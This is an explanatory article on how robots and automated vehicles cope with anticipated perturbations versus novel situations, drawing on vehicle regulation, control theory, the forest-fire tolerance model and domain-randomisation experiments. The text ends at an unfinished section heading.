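# Robustness to Known Perturbations and Adaptability to Novel Situations in Robots

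## What robustness and adaptability mean for a robot

A robot is robust when it keeps working through changes its developers planned for, and adaptable when it copes with things they did not plan for. Suppose a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, is driving in a city its operator has mapped when rain starts and another driver cuts in. The car shows robustness if it slows and carries on because its engineers expected both events and tested for them. A household robot needs adaptability when its owner replaces a dishwasher that has a dial with one that has a touch panel, and nobody at the robot's maker has seen the new model.

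Developers want robots to be both robust and adaptable. Training a robot to withstand a list of known disturbances might also prepare it for disturbances that aren't on the list, or it might fit the robot so closely to the list that it performs worse in every other situation.

### Policies, perturbations and novel situations

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. For tasks such as turning a key in a lock, developers usually train the policy on examples. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the resulting data, as the designer of a set of robot challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

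Those recordings determine the training distribution, meaning the situations in the training data and how often each one occurs. If every recording shows a white mug on a wooden table, the distribution contains no red mugs or glass tables. Developers can widen the distribution by adding more recordings or by varying a simulator's settings, a method called domain randomisation. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

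A perturbation is a change to the conditions of a task that leaves the goal the same. For example, someone might dim the lamp, nudge the arm or slide the mug ten centimetres to the left, but the robot still has to pick up the mug. A perturbation is known if the developers listed its type and range before training or testing. Robustness is how well performance holds up under known perturbations. A novel situation is a task, object, place or event outside the listed types and ranges, and adaptability is how well the robot performs in one.

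Let s(c) be the robot's success rate under conditions c, and let c₀ be the standard test conditions. Robustness compares s(c) with s(c₀) for every c on the developers' list. The comparison can use the average or the worst case, which may differ widely. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time in standard conditions, 88% in dim light and 40% when someone moves the target, its average under perturbation is 64% and its worst case is 40%. A robustness figure means little without the standard success rate, because a robot that succeeds only half the time in every condition is stable but not very useful.

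Adaptability needs two measures. The first is zero-shot success, the success rate in a new setting with no further training on it. The second is improvement per unit of new experience. If s₀ is the zero-shot rate in the new setting and sₙ is the rate after n demonstrations there, the gain per demonstration is (sₙ − s₀)/n. The two measures can rank robots differently. Suppose one robot starts at 60% in an unfamiliar kitchen and reaches 70% after ten demonstrations, while another starts at 20% and reaches 80%. The first is the better choice for an owner who wants the dishes done tonight, but the second gains six percentage points per demonstration, so it suits an owner who can spend an afternoon teaching it. The gain also depends on n, because learning tends to level off, and on the kind of experience being counted, since ten demonstrations by a skilled operator require different resources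 from ten hours of the robot's own trial and error.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, includes both measures in its definition of a cooking task. The robot must make some sandwiches, such as a BLT, zero-shot, and then learn to make a new one, such as peanut butter and jelly, from fewer than ten demonstrations.

### What counts as known

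A perturbation is "known" if the robot's developers anticipated it. The same snowfall can be a known perturbation for one car and a novel situation for another, depending on whether each car's makers tested it in snow.

No list of possible perturbations is ever complete, and *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons that apply to both cars and service robots. People invent new objects after the robot has gone on sale. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. A successful product ends up in places its developers never considered, as when a car trained to drive on the right is used in a country that drives on the left. Attackers look for what the developers missed. Events also combine, so even ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and a street has far more than ten such conditions.

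Combinations of known perturbations can be hard to classify as known or novel. Suppose the developers listed rain and roadworks but tested each alone. Roadworks in the rain contain nothing unlisted, yet nobody has checked that the policy can handle wet, reflective cones. Perturbations stronger than those listed are also hard to classify. Rain twice as heavy as the heaviest on the list is strictly novel because it is outside the range, but a policy that has coped with all lighter rain is more likely to cope with it than with a sandstorm. A test that includes either kind of case should report it separately, because classifying it as known or novel can raise or lower the robot's score for robustness or adaptability.

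Marron and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic that designers can prepare for events they cannot specify in advance. They suggest general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". They also suggest that robots probe their surroundings. For example, a delivery robot could prod a large object in its path to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. The weakness is that a rule for situations the system does not understand works only if the system can recognise them, and the paper leaves that to separate definitions of what counts as danger or confusion. The paper offers design principles and examples but no tests.

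The list is even harder to compile for the models behind many recent household robots. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that, as the AI company Anthropic describes it, maps camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. Developers first train it on a broad body of data, often starting from a model already trained on pictures and text. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on data from a particular task or setting. The result may be a specialist, trained or fine-tuned for one task, or a generalist, a single model for many tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a VLA in twenty kitchens can list those kitchens but can hardly list everything in the earlier data, which may well include a photograph of the new dishwasher's touch panel. Success with that panel would then count as zero-shot, even though the model had already trained on some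 relevant data.

### Where an automated vehicle may drive, and where it must stop

A vehicle maker can shorten the list by restricting where and when the vehicle drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the maker designs an automated vehicle to drive. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries. The driving system must recognise the relevant conditions, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. It must also detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate exits from the ODD.

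Automated valet parking shows how narrow an ODD can be. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added detailed requirements for these systems, the vehicle may go no faster than 30 km/h, and the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Because the ODD is so limited, the Commission sets a stricter requirement that the system avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path as it drives.

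Restricting conditions does not remove surprises, however. The Commission's category of critical scenarios includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", and the vehicle must handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios inside its ODD. A street juggler, one of the oddities that Marron and colleagues suggest developers think about, can step into the road at noon, in dry weather, on a mapped street. An ODD can exclude fog much more easily than it can exclude jugglers. (Engineers have a separate standard, SOTIF, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken.)

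An automated vehicle must stop at the edge of its ODD. The minimal risk condition is the stable state, often a stop, that the vehicle should reach whenever it cannot continue its trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the ODD as reasons for ending a trip this way. Under the EU rules, the vehicle slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle may move off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

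It is less settled whether stopping in a traffic lane qualifies as a minimal risk condition. J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE defines the levels of driving automation, lets the condition vary with the system's failure and the circumstances. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that if the condition is whatever the system can manage at the time, the system always achieves it. The commentary proposes two terms instead. The attainable condition is what this driving system can reach, given its own limits. The expected condition is what a working driving system should reach, given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and of the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but it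 falls short of the expected condition because the vehicle can still roll to the shoulder.

The commentary concedes a drawback, which is that someone has to decide which parts of the car belong to the driving system. Proposed guidance for the UN rules leans towards the permissive reading. Its examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The choice of reading affects any measure of how well robotaxis handle novel situations, because a car that stops in its lane when it cannot interpret a scene counts as a success under one reading and a failure under the other.

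### Why a home is different, and what each product has to prove

A home has no ODD in this sense. Rivière and Denain point out that a company can design a factory around its robots and keep it stable, while a home changes all the time. Its owner buys new pans or a different duvet and moves the sofa, and does not want to retrain the robot each time. A maker can still restrict what the robot does, for example by selling one that only vacuums floors, and such robots have become common despite how little they can do. But customers want a general household assistant because it can do many things, so every restriction makes it less valuable to them.

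Stopping is also less useful in a home than on the road. A robotaxi that does not drive in a snowstorm inconveniences its passengers but protects them. A household robot that stops in front of an unfamiliar dishwasher probably harms nobody, but it leaves the dishes unwashed. If a pan is on the stove, stopping could cause harm.

So different tests apply to the two products. Regulators judge an automated vehicle mainly on how safe it is compared with a human driver within its ODD. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. One version of those rules, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is still a draft. Under a United Nations (2026)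 notice, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

A parallel UN text requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance thresholds, which leaves room for argument about how much evidence is enough. But the manufacturer must describe the ODD, including the other road users and traffic it expects, and this description determines where the evidence has to come from.

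Whether a household robot is good enough is mostly for the buyer to judge. Rivière and Denain argue that in a home, doing many tasks and coping with variety matter more than speed or reliability on any one task. They think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. For picking items in a warehouse, where the surroundings are stable, they set the bar at over 99% reliability. A robotaxi that was only 90% reliable would be dangerous.

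### A disputed word

Rivière and Denain call the quality a robot needs in an ever-changing home "robustness", but by the definitions above it is largely adaptability. In *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, an older paper from the field of dependable computing, Lussier, Chatila and colleagues cited a collection of seventeen definitions of robustness from different sciences. They sorted the definitions by what the system has to tolerate: any situation at all, any adverse situation, only the adverse situations in its specification, or only those beyond its specification. Tolerance of specified adverse situations corresponds to robustness to the perturbations on a developers' list. They called tolerance of adverse situations beyond the specification "extra-tolerance", which is close to zero-shot adaptability.

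They drew that line but based their own definition on a different one. They used "robustness" for adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in lighting, and "fault tolerance" for trouble in the machine itself, such as a flat tyre or a broken sensor. Their "robustness" therefore covers an unexpected obstacle, which a definition based on a list would count as a novel situation. Their usage has some merit, because one mechanism they describe combines a camera, a laser and a bumper to detect obstacles, and a bumper registers a solid object whether or not anyone listed it.

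Official wording is, if anything, broader. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international document on neural networks that European standards bodies have adopted, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No robot could meet that definition if it were taken literally. The definition also counts adaptability as part of robustness, which leaves no way to describe a conflict between the two. Researchers disagree too. The paper cites one account in which a robust model keeps its predictions stable when the input data vary, and another in which it handles unforeseen shifts in the real world.

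Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds unexpected situations to that list. Neither gives a metric or a threshold. Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is never a fixed property of a system, and that a developer has to say what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and against which changes ("robustness to what"). For example, the developer of a household robot might say that the share of plates it puts away unbroken should stay stable across a stated range of lighting and plate sizes. Tamponi and colleagues also want standards for particular domains on top of the general ones, because general wording leaves each provider to choose its own tests. The drawback of their approach is that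 a claim of robustness to a stated range doesn't cover anything outside it, such as the unexpected situations in Recital 75.

European lawmakers have meanwhile delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component, according to a summary of the 2026 amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Machinery, which would include many robots, will fall mainly under its own safety law. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission must write the relevant AI Act requirements into that law in time for August 2028. The legal meaning of robustness for a household robot will therefore depend largely on how the Commission does this.

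## Mathematical arguments for and against a trade-off

Several results in control theory and machine learning concern whether a robot that withstands known perturbations must do worse in novel situations. Some prove a trade-off, but each proof depends on an assumption, for example that the robot can't identify its conditions before it acts, or that it has a fixed budget of some resource. When the assumption doesn't hold, one design can sometimes be both robust and adaptable.

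### Three ways to choose a policy

Let J(π, c) be the score of policy π under conditions c, such as a success rate, a speed or a sum of rewards. Let U be the set of conditions on the developers' list.

A worst-case design picks the policy whose lowest score over the list is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over c in U of J(π, c) ]

The policy is then guaranteed to score at least that minimum under any condition in U. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) describes a variant in which the designer lists probability distributions instead of single conditions and optimises against the least favourable one. The designer has to limit this set because a policy that prepares for everything becomes too conservative.

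An average-case design needs a probability p(c) for each condition:

max over π of [ average of J(π, c), with c drawn from p ]

Domain randomisation normally uses this objective. In the standard version, the developer fixes a range for each quantity, such as friction or the mass of the robot's torso, and the simulator draws values uniformly from these ranges. *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) set out to improve this version.

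In a memory-based design, the policy chooses each action using the history of what it has sensed and done, as well as the current sensor readings. It can infer the conditions from that history, which a policy without memory can't use. Developers can still score a memory-based policy by its worst-case or average performance.

The price of robustness is the performance that a design gives up in ordinary conditions c₀:

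price = J(π₀, c₀) − J(π_U, c₀)

Here π₀ is the best policy for ordinary conditions and π_U is the policy chosen for the whole list. If a robot trained only in good light picks up 95% of mugs in good light, and one also trained for dim light picks up 92% in the same good light, the additional training lowers the success rate in ordinary conditions by three percentage points.

### A car that must stop within 20 metres

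Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 20 metres. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is 9.8 m/s². The developers know that μ lies between 0.3, roughly the value for packed snow, and 0.9, the value for good dry asphalt.

A worst-case design has to assume friction of 0.3, so the car drives at about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) on every road. A car that correctly estimates friction at 0.9 can drive at 18.8 m/s (68 km/h). On dry asphalt, robustness therefore reduces speed by about 8 m/s, or 42%. The table gives each design's stopping distance, including on ice, a condition the developers did not list.

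| Design | Speed | Friction 0.9 | Friction 0.3 | Friction 0.1 (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over 0.3 to 0.9 | 10.8 m/s | 6.7 m | 20 m | 60 m |
| Adaptive, but always estimates 0.9 | 18.8 m/s | 20 m | 60 m | 180 m |
| Adaptive, with correct estimates | 18.8, 10.8 or 6.3 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |

The stopping distance is 20 metres multiplied by the assumed friction and divided by the true friction. The worst-case car needs 60 metres on ice because ice is not on the list of surfaces it was designed for. The adaptive car needs 60 metres on packed snow, which is on the list, because its friction estimate is wrong. The worst-case design therefore risks failure on surfaces that are not on the list, while the adaptive design adds a risk of failure on surfaces that are.

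The two failures also differ in severity. If an obstacle stands 20 metres ahead, the worst-case car on ice hits it at about 8.9 m/s, while the mistaken adaptive car on snow hits it at about 15.3 m/s, with about three times the kinetic energy.

The average-case choice depends on how the developers score a crash. Suppose friction is 0.9 on 95% of trips and 0.3 on the rest, and the score is the car's speed minus a penalty for any trip on which it couldn't stop in time. A car without a friction estimate then scores better on average at 18.8 m/s if the penalty is below about 159 points, even though it is unsafe on 5% of trips. Above that, the average-case car drives at 10.8 m/s everywhere, like the worst-case car. This may partly explain why policies trained with domain randomisation tend to be over-conservative, as Xu and colleagues report, even though their objective is only an average. A car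 that measured friction correctly would average 18.4 m/s and always stop in time at either friction level.

Measuring friction has a drawback, however. Gentle braking shows only that friction is at least as high as that braking required, so the car must sometimes brake hard to learn more. Control engineers have known this problem since about 1960 as dual control. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, explain that a controller facing uncertainty has to combine probing, which improves its estimates, with caution, which keeps it stable. The controller has to balance the two because too much of either harms the other.

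### Bode's integral and the waterbed effect

In the braking example the price comes from ignorance. Feedback control has another trade-off, which remains even when the designer knows the machine perfectly.

A feedback loop measures an error and corrects it. Let L be the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop changes a signal. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is then the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance. If the size of S is 0.1 at some frequency, the loop cuts disturbances there to a tenth; if it is 2, the loop doubles them. Bode's sensitivity integral says that

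∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is frequency in radians per second. The logarithm is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) lays out the assumptions the result needs. The system must be linear, its properties must not change over time, and it must be stable with the feedback on. The loop must have no unstable behaviour of its own before the feedback is connected. Its gain must be a ratio of polynomials with at least two more poles (roots of the denominator) than zeros (roots of the numerator), so at high frequencies it falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.

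Such a loop amplifies disturbances at high frequencies because it reacts late. Its response lags by about half a cycle, so the disturbance has already reversed when the correction arrives, and both push in the same direction. L is then close to a small negative number. If L is −0.2, S is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and the loop makes the disturbance 25% larger.

How much this matters depends on the range of frequencies over which the designer can spread the amplification. Suppose a robot arm's controller reduces every disturbance below 10 rad/s to a tenth of its size. Amplification at higher frequencies must then offset an area of 10 × ln 10, or about 23. If all the amplification is confined to 10 to 20 rad/s, the loop amplifies disturbances there tenfold on average (taking the average of the logarithm). If it is spread evenly between 10 and 110 rad/s, the loop amplifies disturbances there by only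 26%. In principle a designer could spread the amplification over an unlimited range of frequencies, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover note that such designs need excessive bandwidth and are rarely practical.

The trade-off is worse for a robot that is unstable, meaning it would fall over without feedback. The integral then equals π times the sum of the unstable poles' real parts instead of zero. One unstable pole at 3 rad/s adds about 9.4 to the area and raises the amplification in the wider band from 26% to 38%. The integral can also be negative. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², which has only one more pole than zeros. Its integral is −π/2, so the loop attenuates more than it amplifies.

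A second constraint, S + T = 1, holds at each frequency, where T = L/(1 + L) is the complementary sensitivity. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) describes S as representing how well a loop suppresses disturbances and T as representing its stability against modelling errors. Both should be small, but they can't both be small at the same frequency. Where a loop cuts disturbances to a tenth, |T| is at least 0.9, and the designer needs a fairly accurate model of the machine at that frequency. This constraint comes closer than Bode's integral to a conflict between known disturbances and unknown ones.

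Both constraints apply to the motor controllers inside a robot arm, at least near a given pose, where a linear model is a good approximation. They don't apply as they stand to a VLA that turns camera images into movements, because that policy is nonlinear and, if it has memory, its response doesn't depend only on its current input. Bode's integral also describes a trade-off between disturbances at different frequencies, and an unfamiliar appliance, such as a touch-panel dishwasher, isn't a disturbance at some frequency. The integral therefore doesn't imply that training a robot on dim kitchens will make it worse with new appliances.

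### Adaptive controllers that went unstable

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. Much of the early motivation came from autopilots, because a fast aircraft flies in too wide a range of conditions for one fixed setting to work. In a typical rule, a parameter changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by a signal measured from the machine. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable.

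Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that those proofs relied on an assumption that real machines break. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of the machine's poles and exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. But all real machines have fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as the flexing of a robot's arm.

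The weak point was the update rule, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, since the square of a sine wave averages one half. The sum of a constant grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues found two ways this growth could destabilise the system. At a frequency where the loop lags by half a cycle, the growing correction reinforces the error. At other frequencies, the output may look settled while the adjusted parameter slowly drifts out of the safe range.

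They simulated a simple machine whose designer had modelled one pole and missed two fast ones. With a steady command and a small disturbance at 16.1 rad/s, where the lag is half a cycle, the system went unstable. When they moved the disturbance to 8 rad/s, the output seemed to settle to a steady ripple, but a feedback parameter kept drifting until the system went unstable again. The parameter started at −0.65, and the standard stability test, applied to their equations, gives a limit of about −17. Even a constant disturbance eventually made the system unstable. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the instability. The time to instability varied with the inverse square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so halving that remainder made the failure take four times as long.

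Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. This was a fair conclusion about those algorithms, but not about the field as a whole. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy. Designers can make the command signal vary enough for the controller to identify its parameters (persistent excitation), or they can change the update rule so that the parameters can't drift. They compare the second remedy to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises extreme parameter values.

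One such change is to limit the parameter. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) used a method called projection, which slows the parameter as it nears a chosen bound and stops it there. They proved that, for a machine with one modelled pole, all signals stay bounded under any bounded command across a defined class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example.

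The proof still contains a trade-off. The bound must be wide enough for the controller to handle every machine it is designed for, but narrow enough that the loop stays stable at the bound despite dynamics the designer missed. Designing for more machines requires a wider bound, which reduces the amount of unmodeled dynamics the loop can tolerate. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states more generally that the basic stability results hold in the "ideal case", in which the true machine belongs to the set of models used for the design.

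Whether this applies to learned robots depends on what changes while the robot works. Muratore and colleagues point out that classical adaptive controllers change their parameters in proportion to the prediction error, whereas many learned policies take an estimate of the conditions as an extra input and keep their weights fixed. These fixed weights can't drift in the way Rohrs described, though the estimate can still be wrong. A robot that keeps training on its own experience in the owner's home is at greater risk of drift, since small persistent errors could add up in its weights. The Rohrs result does not cover that case, but it is a good reason to test for slow drift over weeks as well as for immediate failure.

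### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, give a more general argument that designing for known hazards creates weakness to unknown ones. Their model is a forest on a square grid, 32 cells wide, where each cell holds a tree or stays empty. A spark lands somewhere and burns the whole connected cluster of trees around it. The designer knows how likely a spark is in each place and arranges the trees to maximise the yield, the average share of the grid still covered with trees after the fire.

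The best designs are dense forests divided by firebreaks, with many breaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. They reach yields above 0.9, but they are very sensitive to anything the designer did not expect. One tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks start to fall where there are few breaks, they can cause the largest fires.

For example, suppose a forester forecasts that 99% of sparks will fall on one half of a 100-hectare forest, and so cuts that half into fifty one-hectare plots and leaves the other half as a single stand. If the forecast is right, the average fire burns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1.5 hectares. If sparks instead fall evenly over the whole forest, the average fire burns 25.5 hectares. With 51 equal plots, the average fire would burn just under 2 hectares in both cases. Compared with equal plots, the specialised layout saves about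 half a hectare per fire when the forecast is right and loses more than 23 extra hectares when it is wrong.

A robot developer who spends the whole demonstration budget on the most common kitchens is like a forester who cuts firebreaks only where sparks usually fall. The analogy is loose, though, because a demonstration in one kitchen may improve a policy in all of them, while a firebreak protects only its own plot. Carlson and Doyle say that their model is not meant to represent any specific system realistically. It doesn't match forests very well either. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of it exactly and found that the frequency of large fires falls off much faster with size in the model than in real forests.

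Their paper also shows that the extreme fragility comes partly from the objective. Carlson and Doyle's designer maximises the average yield, even if that allows an occasional disaster. Newman and colleagues added an adjustable aversion to large losses. On a grid 128 cells wide, the mean yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion, and fires that destroyed everything disappeared. In the terms used here, the price of robustness was 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

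Newman and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that the cautious design would also cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changed spark patterns, since its largest plots are smaller. They warned that the sacrifice could be larger in other models. Still, their results count against the idea that protection from surprises must require a large sacrifice.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

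David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines handle surprises, makes a related distinction without the mathematics. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he describes robustness as the ability to withstand known risks. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) contrasts absorbing a greater range of disruptions with graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past the edge of what it can normally handle. The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, a sudden collapse at that edge.

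Woods proposes measuring the danger by saturation, the share of a system's room for manoeuvre that current events have already used up. At 10.8 m/s on packed snow, the worst-case car is fully saturated. It needs all of its 20 metres to stop, so it would overrun them if the road were slightly more slippery than the list allows. At 8.8 m/s it would need about 13 metres on the same road, and could still stop within 20 metres if the friction coefficient were 0.2.

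Driving more slowly only lengthens the list, though. Graceful extensibility would mean using another response when braking fails, such as steering onto a rough verge or asking a remote operator for help. A household robot that can put down a pan, turn off the stove and call its owner has more graceful extensibility than one that can only stop, even if both succeed equally often on listed tasks.

Woods's evidence consists mainly of case studies, such as how emergency departments reorganise after a mass casualty event. These cases show that organisations under pressure to produce tend to cut spare capacity that they later need. They don't prove that robustness and graceful extensibility must conflict, and people do most of the adapting in them. For robots, the idea is most useful as a prompt to measure what happens when a developer increases a disturbance step by step past the listed limit,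 and whether performance declines slowly or collapses.

### How memory can remove the trade-off

The strongest result against a trade-off is that the best policy with memory scores at least as well as the best policy without it, whether developers measure worst-case or average performance. This holds because a policy with memory can ignore it, so the policies with memory include every policy without it. The same reasoning applies to an extra sensor, or to a larger network that can reproduce everything a smaller one does.

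In the braking example, the gain is large. A car that measures friction correctly drives at 18.8 m/s on asphalt and 10.8 m/s on snow, and its price of robustness is zero.

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show why memory matters particularly in new settings. They study reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After enough practice in the training zoos, the robot reads their maps perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better.

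One experiment tested this point with a guessing game. A program is shown a picture of a piece of clothing and keeps guessing what it is until it is right, losing a point for each mistake. A standard algorithm learned to repeat the same answer every time. This is ideal on the training pictures, where its first answer is right, but if its first answer to a new picture is wrong, it never reaches the right one. A version that ruled out each wrong answer and tried the next most likely one adapted better to new pictures without doing worse on the training ones.

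Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the hidden fact is which environment the agent is in, out of all those consistent with its training data. The agent starts with a probability for each environment and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × probability of the latest observation if c is true

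A policy that plans with such beliefs is called Bayes-adaptive. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy with the best average score in this problem also has the best expected score in the new setting. In general, this policy needs memory. A policy that is optimal in one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily badly by comparison, and even being optimal in many of them does not guarantee a good score.

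The proof assumes that the true environment is drawn from the agent's starting probabilities. If the agent gives the true environment a starting probability of zero, Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever the agent observes, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Memory therefore helps with an unlisted condition only if the estimator can represent it. Suppose the adaptive car's software considers only friction values between 0.3 and 0.9. On ice it will settle on 0.3, drive at 10.8 m/s and need 60 metres to stop, like the worst-case car. A car that measures friction without such limits would slow to 6.3 m/s and stop in time.

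Computing the ideal policy exactly is also intractable in all but the simplest problems. Ghosh and colleagues built an approximation from four linked policies and trained it on 200 levels of each of four video games. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. The four policies had no memory, so the experiment supports planning for uncertainty more than memory. Experiments on physical and simulated robots test memory more directly.

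A larger network can represent a better policy, but training may not find it. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that one type of adaptive controller stays stable as long as the unmodelled part of the machine's behaviour is below a threshold. If the controller uses a neural network as its model, making the network deeper or wider may shrink the unmodelled part. It may also lower the threshold, because a larger network's output can change more sharply when its input changes slightly. Enlarging the network could therefore make the controller either more or less stable.

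### Which assumptions produce a trade-off

Among the conditions the developers listed, robustness requires giving up some performance only if the best action differs between conditions and the policy cannot act on that difference. If one policy is best in every listed condition, there is no trade-off. If the robot can tell the conditions apart easily and before its choice matters, a policy with memory can take the best action in each. Telling them apart in time is often the hard part. For example, a car may detect that the road is icy only when it brakes for a child, after it has already chosen its speed.

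A robot may be unable to act on the difference for several reasons. It may lack the information, as in the braking example, or have the information but react too late, as in Bode's integral. The designer may also have to divide a fixed resource between conditions in advance, as with Carlson and Doyle's firebreaks. For learned robots, that resource could be demonstrations, training time or network capacity, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is scarce. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) treats unmodelled dynamics and unseen data as two versions of one problem, which suggests that methods from one field may be useful in the other, though a theorem about one would still have to be proved for the other.

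A trade-off between performance on listed perturbations and performance on unlisted ones follows only with a further assumption about how the unlisted ones differ. On ice, a car whose speed is set for snow, the worst condition on the list, needs 60 metres to stop, while a car whose speed is set for dry asphalt needs 180. Preparing for snow helps on ice because both call for lower speed. If the unlisted event were a lorry approaching fast from behind, the slower car would be worse off.

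No theorem guarantees success outside every assumed set. Two streets, for example, might look identical to a car's sensors, each with a large box in the road. In one, the box is empty and stopping would cause a pile-up; in the other, it is full of bricks and the car must stop. Any policy receives the same inputs in both streets, so it stops with the same probability, q, in each. It succeeds with probability q in the street with the bricks and 1 − q in the other, so its worst-case probability of success can't exceed one half. To guarantee more, the developers have to assume that one of the streets doesn't occur or is rare, or that the car has time to find out which street it is in.

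## Experiments on robots that resist or estimate changed physical conditions

Simulators let researchers test these arguments on walking robots and robot hands. A researcher can make a simulated robot heavier, make the floor more slippery or delay the motors by ten milliseconds while keeping everything else the same, then count falls over thousands of attempts to measure the effect of that change. Most of these experiments compare a robust policy, which has to move in a way that works across a range of conditions, with an adaptive policy, which estimates the current conditions and moves accordingly.

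### How domain randomisation works

Researchers train both kinds of policy with domain randomisation. They choose which physical quantities to vary and set a range for each. In *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025), for example, the ranges for a four-legged robot were ±30% for friction, ±10% for motor strength, up to 5 kg for payload and up to 15 milliseconds for delays. At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws a random value from each range. The robot tries the task under those conditions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score. Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues note in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022) that the method is easy to add to an existing learning algorithm, since only the random draw has to be added.

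The ranges are the developers' list of known perturbations, expressed as numbers. With narrow ranges, a walking robot can take long strides, but the real floor may lie outside the ranges. Wide ranges force a robot that can't identify the conditions to take short, slow steps on every floor. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, write that if the ranges are very wide, the policy may not learn the task at all.

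### How wide the ranges should be

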